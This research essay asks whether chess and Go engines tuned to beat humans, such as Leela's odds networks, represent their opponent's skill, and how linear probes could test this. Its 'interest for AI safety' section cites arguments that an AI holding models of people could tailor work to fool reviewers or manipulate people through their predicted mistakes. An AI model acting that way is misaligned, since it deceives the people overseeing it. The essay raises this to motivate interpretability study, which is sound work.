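# Probing game networks tuned to beat humans for knowledge of the opponent's skill and habits

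## What would it mean for a game network to represent its opponent?

Chess engines, programs that choose chess moves, have been too strong for the best human players for more than twenty years, so people who want a contest play odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. The best-known engines tuned to win odds games against people come from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), an engine that starts without a knight breaks even in long games against a grandmaster rated about 2600. A side that starts a knight down should lose against correct play. These engines win because people make mistakes, and their networks learned from games against an engine that emulates strong human play, as Marcogio9 (2024) explained in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*.

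A game network tuned to beat humans might represent its particular opponent's skill, style and tendency to make mistakes. Or it might have learned to play as if every opponent were equally fallible. Researchers can look for the difference by probing, which means training a simple model to predict a property from the network's internal activations. It helps to decide first what result would count as evidence that the network represents its opponent.

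### Equilibrium play and exploitation

A program that plans ahead in a two-player game needs a rule for predicting the other player's replies. Lai (2015) describes the usual rule in *Giraffe*, a thesis on a chess engine that taught itself. The engine treats the opponent as a copy of itself that never errs. Minimax, the classic planning method, uses this rule. It finds the most damaging reply to each move, then picks the move for which that reply does the least harm. If both sides play this way perfectly, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) point out a drawback in *The M\* Algorithm*, which is that a minimax program plays the same way against a novice as against an expert.

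Exploitation means leaving equilibrium play to profit from an opponent's mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, explains it with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can beat a player who throws each option at random with equal probability in the long run, but that player also gains nothing from an opponent who always throws rock. Always throwing paper wins every round against the rock-thrower and loses every round once the rock-thrower switches to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in games with hidden information, uses the standard measure of this risk, exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium value an opponent could gain with the best possible counter-strategy.

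In chess, exploitation often takes the form of a trap. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and suppose the engine has a safe move with an expected score of 0.30. Another move sets a trap to which there is only one good reply. If the opponent finds the reply, the engine can expect 0.10; if not, 0.90. Write $q$ for the probability that the opponent finds it. The trap is then worth

$$0.10\,q + 0.90\,(1-q) = 0.90 - 0.80\,q,$$

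which is more than 0.30 whenever $q$ is below 0.75. Minimax in effect sets $q$ to 1 and plays safe. Lai describes the same dilemma in words and gives the reason why nearly all engines resolve it conservatively: counting on mistakes is risky, partly because what looks like a mistake may not be one. Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1993), in *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search*, worked out the opposite policy, in which a program anticipates a fallible opponent's errors and accepts moves that minimax would reject.

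The calculation doesn't refer to any individual opponent. Suppose half of all opponents find the reply 50% of the time and the other half find it 90% of the time. The average $q$ is 0.70, and the trap scores 0.34 across all opponents. An engine that always sets the trap comes out ahead without learning which kind of player it faces, though it would score higher if it could tell them apart.

The bolder move can also be the better one against a stronger opponent. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which each side sees only part of the board. In one endgame, the side that is slightly behind has a sacrifice that wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent. The sacrifice is probably the best move against a perfect player, but a weak player would probably lose the endgame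 anyway, so gambling against one lowers the expected score. By design, Obscuro does not estimate what kind of opponent it is playing, and its developers accept that it may do worse against weak players than a program built to exploit them.

### What there is to look at inside

Most of the engines at issue here inherit the design of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, which Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes in detail. One neural network takes in a position and has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives the expected result. Search is the look-ahead procedure that calls the network on many future positions before the engine moves; AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulated lines per move. At each position $s$ along a line, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

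$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

in the form that Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, sets out. Here $Q$ is the average value found so far beneath the move, $P$ is the policy head's probability for it, $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to that move, $N(s)$ counts the visits to all moves from the position, and $c$ is a constant. In match play the engine then makes the move with the most visits.

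The same formula and network choose both sides' moves, so the look-ahead has the opponent playing as the engine would, as in minimax. For a self-play network, meaning one that learned from games against itself, strong replies are therefore built into both the search and the value head. In the trap example, if the network's training partner nearly always found the reply, the value head will put the position after the trap near 0.10. If training continues against opponents who find the reply 70 percent of the time, that value should drift towards 0.34. The network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, then reflect the average $q$, but the network may not contain any number that represents $q$.

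Weights stay the same during play. Activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way from the position to the two outputs, change with every position, and they are what a probe reads. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version as a way to follow what happens from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes it as

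$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. To look for opponent strength, a researcher would collect positions from games by players of known rating, record the activations, fit $W$ and $b$ on some of the games and test the predictions on the rest. High accuracy means that the rating is decodable from that layer. Low accuracy is harder to read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information can be present in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly, while a very flexible probe may learn the task by itself and reveal little about the network.

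The obvious label for strength is the Elo rating, a number from which one can compute the expected score between two players. For ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, player $i$'s expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}},$$

so a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. Only the difference counts: 2400 against 2200 is the same as 1800 against 1600. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, draws out a consequence that matters for probing. Results alone fix ratings only up to a shift and a change of scale, so 1900 means something within one pool of players and may mean something else in another.

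### Three claims of rising strength

A network represents its opponent in the weakest sense if it has a built-in assumption about opponents, which is an expectation fixed in the weights and the same for every opponent. The 0.34 in the trap example would be a built-in assumption.

A stronger claim is that the network forms an opponent estimate, an internal quantity that changes with evidence about that particular opponent. In chess, the evidence could be the opponent's earlier moves or a rating supplied as an input, as in some of the Maia networks, which predict the moves people play. If the opponent has already missed three simple tactics, an estimate of $q$ should have fallen, whereas a built-in assumption about $q$ will be unchanged.

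A still stronger claim is that the network uses the estimate to choose its moves. If it does, changing the estimate from outside while keeping the position the same should make the network more or less likely to choose the trap, in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

Probes test some of these claims better than others. A probe for ratings will miss a built-in assumption, because the assumption is the same for every opponent while ratings vary. Comparing the odds network's evaluations with those of the self-play network it came from would be a better way to find such an assumption. A successful probe is evidence that the network estimates something about its opponent, but it doesn't show that the network uses the estimate, because later layers may ignore information that an earlier layer carries.

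A poker experiment shows how the two weaker claims can be distinguished in practice. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent that reads a record of all previous hands against the same opponent, then hid that record at test time without changing the weights. In Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards, the agent won 1.10 big blinds (the standard unit of stake) per hand from the weak opponents it had trained against. With the record hidden it won 0.54, noticeably more than an equilibrium strategy wins from the same opponents. About half of the profit therefore depended on evidence about the particular opponent from earlier hands. The rest looks much like a built-in assumption, although the agent could still see the opponent's bets in the current hand. Murgoci and colleagues also caution that nothing in the training prepared the agent to play sensibly without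 its record. These results measure winnings, so they do not show what form the information takes inside the network.

### Strength, style and error-proneness

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that uses part of the interaction history to predict a property of interest, such as the agent's next action, its goals, or a class of behaviour like "defensive". For a chess opponent, at least three properties are worth separating. Strength concerns results and is what the Elo rating measures. Style is the kind of move and position a player favours, regardless of strength. Error-proneness is how much worse than the best moves a player's moves are expected to be in positions of a given difficulty.

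Whether the trap is worth playing depends on how often the opponent errs in that sort of position, and two players rated 1900 could easily differ in this. The trap scores 0.22, and is a mistake, against a sharp tactician who finds the reply 85 percent of the time, but it scores 0.42 against a player who wins mostly in endgames and finds the reply 60 percent of the time. A network could not distinguish these players by rating alone, even if it estimated both ratings perfectly.

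An opponent's style, as well as their skill, affects how much they can be exploited. Poker players classify one another by how often they enter a hand and how often they raise when they could call. In Leduc Hold'em, Murgoci and colleagues found the largest gains against opponents who raise at nearly every opportunity and very small gains against overcautious ones, although both types play badly.

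An opponent's properties can also be hard to distinguish. Iida and colleagues concluded that an impetuous opponent has the same disadvantage as one who looks fewer moves ahead. If impetuousness and limited lookahead call for the same counterplay, a network that learns only from results gains little by representing them separately, and a probe for either one might detect a mixture of both.

### Does exploitation need a model of the opponent?

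Albrecht and Stone distinguish explicit from implicit modelling. An explicit model outputs separate predictions about the other agent, which a planner can then use. An implicit model encodes aspects of the other agent inside some other structure or process. Explicit models are easier to inspect and can serve more than one planner, while implicit ones may gain from merging modelling with planning. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which favours implicit modelling, found only limited improvement from adding explicit predictions.

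An odds network has no output for the opponent's rating or style. Its closest thing to an explicit prediction is the set of move probabilities its policy head gives on the opponent's turn. Any further model of the opponent would be implicit. Albrecht and Stone apply that term both to learners that treat the other agent as part of the environment's dynamics and to programs that switch between stored strategies, each suited to a different opponent, according to which is doing well. A learner of the first kind, trained against one fixed population, acquires a built-in assumption about its opponents, whereas a program that switches strategies responds to the opponent it is playing. Calling a model implicit therefore does little to settle which of the three claims is true.

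The literature contains two views of what exploiting an opponent requires, and *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) includes both. Its abstract calls opponent modelling "essential" for exploiting suboptimal opponents, but its mathematics requires less. Let $T(s, a, a')$ describe what happens in state $s$ when the learner plays $a$ and the opponent plays $a'$. If the opponent's policy is fixed, one can draw $a'$ from that policy and write $T(s, a)$, which makes the opponent part of the environment and turns the two-player game into a one-player problem. A learner that maximises its reward in that problem will exploit the opponent, and it only has to learn which moves tend to be followed by good results.

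An engine's moves alone cannot show whether it represents its opponent or has only learned which positions score well. Descriptions of odds play tend to favour the first reading. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* observes that the engine steers for pawn structures in which people lack experience, and adds that "Leela knows that too". Perhaps it does, but it would make the same choices if such structures had simply scored well in training. How the network was trained should help decide between the readings. If every opponent came from one population and the input held no clue to the individual, learned regularities are enough to explain the play. The case for an opponent estimate is stronger when the training opponents differed, the input carried evidence of the difference, and the best move depended on it.

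### The interest for AI safety

AI safety researchers have their own reason to care which reading is right. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for more work on advanced AI that is safe without modelling people. They argue that human models can make audits less reliable. If a system designs a city's transit network without any model of people, human reviewers' approval is good evidence that the design is good, but a system that does model people may have fitted the design to the reviewers' judgement. They also argue that a good psychological model could help a system manipulate people, because it can be used to infer what mistakes they might make and what they might overlook. They admit that such models are hard to avoid, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, and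 they do not present their case as decisive. They are worried about systems far more capable than a chess engine, whose knowledge of human error need not extend beyond the board. But training does reward an odds engine for exploiting human mistakes, and chess has exact rules and strong reference engines to measure those mistakes against. This makes an odds engine a convenient place to check whether a model of the person appears when nobody has designed one in.

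## Where does the human opponent enter an odds engine or a human-aware chess bot?

Developers can build expectations about human opponents into a chess program through its search settings, its network's training games, or the network's inputs. The choice matters for probing because search settings act outside the network, so changing them leaves the weights and the activations for any given position unchanged. Training games change the weights, and inputs change the activations. Leela's odds bots rely on search settings and training games. Human-aware bots, which use a network trained to predict people's moves, rely mainly on inputs such as a player's rating.

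### Contempt

Contempt is an engine setting that evaluates positions as if the opponent were weaker by a stated margin. In 2023, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) introduced a form of contempt that adjusts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss given by its network's value head. The user enters a playing level and a rating gap, and the search converts the network's chances into those expected between players of that level with that gap. For games at knight odds, Lc0 suggested a level of 2700 and a gap of 250. A later Lc0 update on its bots at the chess site Lichess lists 3300 and 450.

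Contempt is a crude model of a person. According to the Lc0 project, it doesn't weaken the search, which still finds combinations beyond the stated playing level. In the trap example, contempt would raise the value of every line for the engine, but the search would still have the opponent find the one good reply. Contempt also doesn't change the policy head's move probabilities, so the project recommends searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended effect.

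The network was another problem because it had learned from ordinary chess. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that play deteriorated quickly as more pieces went missing. Without its bishops, the engine played as though they were still on the board and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence creates.

### Search-contempt

Joshi's search-contempt changes the replies that the look-ahead expects from the opponent. It works like this:

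1. Where the engine is to move, the search picks moves by the usual formula throughout.
2. Where the opponent is to move, the search uses the same formula until the position has received a set number of visits, $N_{scl}$.
3. It then freezes the way those visits are divided among the opponent's replies.
4. On every later visit, it picks a reply at random in the frozen proportions.

The probability of following reply $a$ from position $s$ is from then on

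$$P_{\text{mcts}}(s,a) = \frac{N_{scl}(s,a)}{N_{scl}},$$

where $N_{scl}(s,a)$ is the number of visits that reply had received at the moment of freezing. A reply keeps its share however badly it turns out for the opponent. If $N_{scl}$ is infinite, nothing ever freezes and the procedure is the ordinary search.

Suppose $N_{scl}$ is 40 in the trap example, and the good reply has received 24 of the first 40 visits. The search then gives the opponent a 60 percent chance of finding that reply, however long the search runs, so the trap's value is 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the safe move. An ordinary search would keep shifting visits towards the good reply, and after thousands of visits the trap's value would fall towards 0.10.

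The frozen proportions come partly from the network, because the policy head's probabilities strongly influence which replies the search tries over the first few dozen visits. If the policy head gives human mistakes high probability on the opponent's turn, search-contempt preserves that weighting, whereas a longer ordinary search would override it.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent, which he doesn't name. The engine won the following share of games:

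| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary search plays better as it looks deeper, but only up to a point. Beyond that it plays worse, because it assumes the opponent will reply like an engine and stops playing for mistakes. The developers had therefore capped it at about 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Search-contempt lets the engine play at full strength while still assuming a fallible opponent. Win rates against one unnamed opponent are weak evidence of how the bots do against people, but Joshi also reports that they gained about 150 Elo points against humans online.

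The limit can also be too low. In the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Larry Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster who tunes and runs the bots, gives the queen-odds limit as 40, the estimated level of a fair opponent at those odds. He thinks this setting probably causes the bot's occasional blunders, because a search that models the opponent as this weak can miss a simple refutation.

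Later versions try to correct this. A developer who posts as lucario6607 describes the change in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a December 2025 thread begun by Kaufman. Part of the search now runs normally, to catch blunders, while the rest samples from the frozen replies, and the sampled share grows as the search continues. Leela Chess Zero adds that the bots now search more positions once the engine's own position is no longer objectively lost. As the developers describe them, none of these changes depends on how the human opponent has been playing.

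### Games against imitation humans

For their first year, the odds bots used ordinary Leela networks with contempt. Volunteers then began to train networks for particular odds, and Kaufman says these turned out much stronger. The volunteers fine-tuned a strong self-play network, called the parent network, by continuing to train it on new games. In these games, a Leela network, sometimes with contempt, starts a piece or more down against a human-imitating network.

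At first the opponents were networks such as Maia 2200, Elite 1, Elite 2 and Maia 1900, which imitates players rated about 1900. Later the volunteers made some opponent networks of their own. Kaufman puts the number of games at 100,000 to 500,000, depending on the network, and expects that training from scratch would take millions.

The two sides never switch colours in these games. According to lucario6607, this lets the network learn odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so that the search can look for moves that people are likely to miss. When White gives the odds, White's moves come from Leela, and Black's come from Maia, a network that imitates people. The policy head learns to predict the moves in these games, so its probabilities on Black's turn are a model of human moves. It learns those moves from Maia rather than directly from people, so it will have picked up Maia's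 errors too.

The value head learns from the results of the same games, so the expectation that Black will make mistakes is built into its evaluations. That expectation now comes from the weights instead of the settings. According to Lc0's piece-odds post, the bots no longer need contempt to allow for how difficult a position is, and they need to search fewer positions to find reasonable moves.

Those training opponents differed in strength, at least across the project as a whole. If a single network's training set mixed several of them, information about which one it was playing could have been useful, but a Leela network's input contains only the game and would not have identified the opponent directly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built for Leela that take in the current position and the seven before it. If the odds networks keep that format,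 their input on the engine's turn includes the opponent's last four moves.

Kaufman also chooses between new networks and settings mostly by testing them against human-like networks of suitable strength, rather than against people. When he moved the queen-odds bot to a larger network in December 2025, it gained about 50 Elo points against bots in these tests. Early results against people showed a similar or larger gain, which suggests that the human-like networks are a reasonable guide to how a bot will perform against people.

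The networks have also changed often enough to matter for a study. In April 2025, Kaufman said that the queen-odds network was public and the knight- and rook-odds network was private. By December, the project had replaced the original queen-odds network twice, so anyone who probes the first public file is studying an older network than the one the current bot uses.

### Why colour matters

A network fine-tuned in this way needs a way to distinguish the side that should play odds chess from the side that should play like a human. The missing piece is one clue, but it becomes less reliable as captures even out the material. Colour is another clue, and it stays the same for the whole game. In training, White is always the strong side and Black the imitation human.

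The network expects White to play like an engine and Black to play like a human, so its expectations are reversed when Leela gives odds as Black. A special version of Lc0 therefore has an option called SwapColors, which exchanges the colours whenever the program queries the network. Exchanging the colours and flipping the board leaves the chess unchanged, so any large change in the network's output must come from what it has learned about the two sides. The swap can help test whether the network relies on an opponent model.

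Leela does better against people as White than as Black, though one-sided training may explain only part of the gap. Kaufman cites a survey of queen-odds games from March and April 2025, played with three minutes per player and two seconds added per move. To break even, a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 when Leela played White, but only 2607 when it played Black. Kaufman points out that the network was trained only for White. But by Lc0's estimate, colour is worth about 100 Elo points in odds chess generally, which would leave roughly 60 of the 160 points for the training to explain.

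### Results against grandmasters

The first fine-tuned knight-odds network played an unofficial 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in 2024, with fifteen minutes per player and ten seconds added per move. Marcogio9 reports that the network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best previous record against grandmasters at knight odds and that speed was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by the engine Komodo Dragon across three matches.

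Rook odds followed in 2025. Leela Chess Zero collected the bot's blitz games against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, played after the upgrade in February, the month search-contempt arrived. Most of these games allowed three minutes plus two seconds per move, and the bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The Jerusalem event of November 2025 was played at classical speed, with ninety minutes plus thirty seconds per move, and had no grandmasters. The bot won 18 of its 31 rook-odds games there, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166.

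Those scores correspond to performance ratings of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical chess. People with more time make fewer of the mistakes the engine relies on, so how often they err depends heavily on the clock as well as on the player. The odds networks' training doesn't appear to account for the clock.

In Jerusalem the bot's performance rating also rose with the strength of its opponents, to 2417 against titled players, though the numbers are small and many of the players were young and probably underrated. According to Leela Chess Zero, the engine treats any opponent as strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds. When the opening goes badly, it will accept an early draw by repetition even against a weaker player it could probably outplay later. This is consistent with an engine that has a fixed assumption about its opponent and no estimate of the person it is facing.

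The 2026 results come from an open challenge in which the bot gave up its queen for a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 percent in its first 300 games against strong players, most of them international masters, at three minutes per player or similar speeds. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the new speed. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, despite losing on the first day.

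This bot had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds. Whatever that network had learned about beating people was therefore useful at a handicap it wasn't trained for. The match results can't show how much of the bot's success came from the network and how much came from the search.

### Ratings as inputs

Human-aware bots are trained on a different task, predicting the move a person will play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced the original Maia as nine separate networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games between two players in the same band. Maia 1500 doesn't need a rating input because it was trained only on players at about that level. It is also no help with mismatched games, because its training data included none.

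McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared some of the nine Maia networks and found that any two chose the same move in 65 to 79 percent of positions. Agreement was lowest between Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, so an 800-point difference in rating changes the most likely move in only about a third of positions. This limits how much a network could learn about a player's rating from any one move.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether the player's next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. One version took only the board as input, and another also took the players' ratings and the time on their clocks. The second version's output is close to an explicit estimate of how error-prone the player is.

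Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs, an approach called skill conditioning. Maia-2 sorts each rating into a band and looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for that band. Convolutional layers turn the board into a set of feature maps, and attention layers then decide how to combine them. In an attention layer, each item produces a query that determines which other items it draws information from. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

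$$Q^* = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W^*,$$

where $e_a$ is the embedding for the player to move, $e_o$ is the opponent's, $\oplus$ joins the two lists end to end, and $W^*$ is a learned matrix. The same position can therefore lead the network to emphasise different features for a 1200 player and a 1900 player. Games between unequal players are rare, so Tang and colleagues sampled them more often in training. Otherwise the network would have had little reason to treat the two ratings separately.

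Another test checked whether the model's predictions change sensibly with rating. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27 percent of sampled positions, compared with 1 percent for the original set of Maia networks.

Maia-3, the human-imitating network in *Chessformer*, doesn't use bands. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and represents a rating $k$ as a mixture of them:

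$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

For a player rated 2000, the embedding is a mixture of 60 percent weak and 40 percent strong. The network attaches both players' embeddings to each of the board's 64 squares before any other processing. Monroe and colleagues took the idea of mixing embeddings from Allie, a bot modeled on a language model and described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024). Allie's weak and strong endpoints are ratings of 500 and 3000.

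In this design, all the possible ratings lie on a straight line in the network's input, so a linear probe can read the rating there even if the network has learned nothing about skill. Finding skill with a probe in Maia-2 or Maia-3 therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has learned about it.

A network that predicts moves may gain little from the opponent's rating, even when it is given that rating. While the rating of the player to move affects nearly every prediction, the opponent's matters only if people play differently against stronger or weaker opponents. Tang and colleagues suggest that they do, for instance by playing more aggressively against weaker ones. The opponent's rating is more useful to the value head, because the expected score depends on the gap between the two players. Allie's value head sometimes predicted results better than Stockfish, a far stronger engine,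 and Zhang and colleagues think this may be because Allie is given the ratings and Stockfish isn't. A probe for the opponent's strength might therefore do better on the activations that feed the value head than on those used only to choose a move.

### What move history adds

A rating describes a player before the game starts. The moves could reveal more, including style, current form or a rating that lags behind the player's real strength. Maia-2 can't use this evidence because the current position is the only position it receives. Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions. Allie's input starts with two items that encode the players' ratings, followed by every move from the start of the game. It predicts the next move, how long a person would take to play it, and the result of the game.

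Kumar (2026), in *Otter*, measured how much move history and time information help a network predict human moves. Otter receives the last 20 moves, both ratings, the type of game and the time remaining. A version without history or time information predicted 47.6 percent of human moves. Adding the earlier moves raised this to 52.9 percent, and adding time information raised it to 55.2 percent. Kumar concludes that ignoring earlier moves is the main weakness of networks that see only the position.

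That conclusion is probably too strong. Maia-2 also sees only the position, yet it reached 53.3 percent on its own test set, so Otter's version without history was a weak baseline. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured a gain of only about 3 percentage points from giving the original Maia the previous 12 half-moves, six by each side. (Monroe and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe Maia as having no move history, but the original paper includes it.)

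A network can also gain from move history without modelling the player. Recent moves can reveal a plan in progress or an opening that the player has memorised. In Otter, history and time information together helped most during the first five moves by each side, adding 12.6 percentage points, when players had had little chance to show how strong they were.

Monroe and colleagues found no significant gain when they extended Maia-3's history from seven positions to 31, and Kumar found that going from ten moves to twenty added only 0.3 percentage points. Larger gains would have been a better sign that the networks were learning about the individual, since evidence of skill or style ought to keep accumulating over a longer history. But these networks already receive the ratings, so there may be little left to infer. An odds network has no rating input and might gain more from a long record, but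 it probably gets only a short one.

History and ratings also affect how a bot plays. Zhang and colleagues set Allie to its opponent's rating and let it search longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. They tested several bots in 7,483 games against people on Lichess. With this search, Allie's playing strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points, compared with 146 for the original Maia. Allie uses the rating to make the game even. A bot could also use it to win more often, but Allie was not trained to do that.

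### KataGo's handicap input

The Go engine KataGo trains its network to win using an input for relative strength. In *KataGo new run*, KataGo's author, lightvector, described the method in January 2020. In a small share of self-play games, one side gets a much larger search than the other but starts at a disadvantage, such as handicap stones for its opponent. The input indicates whether the network is choosing moves for the side with the larger or smaller search.

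The network soon learns that the side with more search wins more often than the position warrants, especially in messy positions. It learns to complicate the game for that side and to play solidly for the other. In a handicap game against a person, KataGo uses a setting called playoutDoublingAdvantage to mark its own turns as those of the stronger side and the opponent's as those of the weaker side. The search runs as usual, and only the network's outputs change.

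Colour plays a similar role in the Leela odds networks, although nobody designed it as an input. The two engines also train against different kinds of opponent. In KataGo's training, the weaker side always plays as well as it can and, according to lightvector, is still at the level of a very strong amateur. It has a weaker search but no human habits.

KataGo has a separate network for human habits. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes this network, from July 2024, as trained to predict the moves of people across all ranks and many periods. *KataGo v1.15.x* explains that users can choose a rank to imitate, or professional play from a given year as far back as 1800. The project suggests that developers might also use the network to estimate a player's rank, presumably by checking which setting best predicts that player's moves.

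### Imitating people and exploiting them

Predicting human moves and beating humans are different training goals, and representing skill helps with each in a different way. Once the trap is on the board, a human-imitating network should give the good reply a probability of $q$, and $q$ should rise with the rating the network receives. The network has to represent something about skill to predict well. But predicting well doesn't require it to prefer the trap on the move before. If most players of the given rating would choose the safe move, the network will choose it too.

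Training to win, by contrast, rewards a network for setting the trap, but the network can learn to do so without representing $q$. Finding a player's rating inside Maia-2 therefore doesn't show that an odds network contains anything similar.

The two goals also place different demands on predictions of mistakes. Kumar reports that Otter underpredicts blunders because it favours the most common move and any particular blunder is rare. This hardly affects its accuracy, since a good guess at the most likely move is usually right. But an engine that exploits mistakes depends on the probabilities of less likely moves. A blunder with a 20 percent probability will rarely be the network's top prediction, but that probability may determine whether a trap is worth setting.

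The Leela odds networks use one set of weights to imitate human moves on the human side's turn and to learn from an engine that profits from mistakes on the engine's turn. Features that help the network predict a person's reply may therefore also be available when it chooses the engine's move. The training doesn't guarantee this, because the network could keep the two tasks separate and use colour to switch between them.

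| System | What it receives about the opponent | What else it could learn from | What it is trained to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela with contempt | Nothing; the rating gap affects only the search | Current and recent positions | Win against itself |
| Leela odds networks | Nothing explicit; colour marks the human side | Current and recent positions | Win from a piece or more down, and predict a human-imitating network's replies |
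| Maia | Nothing; each network covers one rating band | Last 12 half-moves | Predict human moves and results |
| Maia-2 | Both players' ratings, in bands | Current position only | Predict human moves and results |
| Maia-3 | Both players' ratings, on a continuous scale | Seven previous positions | Predict human moves and results |
| Allie | Both players' ratings and the time control | Every earlier move of the game | Predict human moves, thinking times and results |
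| Otter | Both players' ratings, in bands, and time information | Last 20 moves | Predict human moves and results |
| KataGo with handicap input | Which side has the larger search | The game position | Win self-play games between unequal sides |
| KataGo's human-imitating network | The rank or period to imitate | The game position | Predict human moves |

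## Can the network tell one opponent from another, and does it pay to?

A network can be expected to learn an estimate of its opponent's skill only if its input contains evidence about the opponent and using that evidence improves its results in training. A researcher can check both conditions before training a probe to get a rough idea of how well any probe could do.

### What the input contains

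A network computes each layer's activations from its input, so no layer can hold more information about the particular opponent than the input does. If $O$ is a property of the opponent, $x$ the input and $h$ the activations at any layer, then

$$I(O;h) \le I(O;x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The weights can add what is true of opponents on average, but that is the same for everyone the network plays.

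*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of how a Leela network chooses moves, describes the network's input as 112 planes, or eight-by-eight grids of numbers. Thirteen describe the current position, and 91 describe the previous seven positions in the same way. The other eight hold castling rights, the side to move, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and two constants. The input includes no rating or clock, so the only direct evidence about the opponent is their last four moves.

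A Leela network has no memory, so it would have to compute any estimate of the opponent afresh for each position. As the search looks ahead, the moves it tries replace real moves in the history. Seven half-moves ahead, no real moves are left, so the history contains no direct evidence about the opponent. An odds network could therefore estimate its opponent from recent moves near the start of the search and lose that estimate deeper in the search. A model that reads the whole game as a sequence of moves, such as Allie, has much more evidence about the opponent.

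Self-play networks also use the move history in a different way, as evidence about the position. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, explains this in a comment quoted in Hoffmann's forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*. In self-play, a strong search chose the recent moves, so the network can treat them as good and favor a continuation that fits them. Wu imagines a corridor with a lever at each end, only one of which is worth pulling. If a strong search has just stepped left, the left lever is probably the one to pull. The network doesn't need to identify who played the last move to use it this way. A network fine-tuned for odds games starts with this tendency and would have to learn to rely less on the human side's moves.

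The history of earlier positions doesn't seem to matter much for ordinary play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports only a marginal improvement from including it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) fine-tunes a Leela network to work without past positions before studying it. This simplifies the analysis, but it makes the network poorly suited to a search for an opponent estimate, because the network no longer receives the opponent's recent moves.

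### How much a few moves reveal

Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be a weaker player who blunders on 6 percent of moves or a stronger one who blunders on 1.5 percent. A blunder is four times as likely to come from the weaker player as from the stronger one (a likelihood ratio of 4), so seeing one multiplies the odds of facing the weaker player by 4. A move that isn't a blunder has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.985, or about 0.954, so it lowers those odds slightly.

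If the moves are independent, their ratios multiply and the logarithms of the ratios add up. Natural logarithms measure the evidence in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When the opponent really is the weaker player, the average evidence per move is

$$0.06 \ln 4 + 0.94 \ln 0.954 \approx 0.039 \text{ nats}.$$

Four moves give 0.16 nats of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. Thirty moves give 1.2 nats, which multiplies them by about 3.2. Evidence builds up more slowly against the stronger player, at 0.025 nats per move.

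The weaker player plays four moves without a blunder 78 percent of the time, so four clean moves lower the probability of facing that player only from 50 to 45 percent. The best possible guess based on blunders is right 58 percent of the time after four moves and 74 percent after thirty. If blunders in the history were the only evidence, no probe of a Leela network could be expected to do better than 58 percent.

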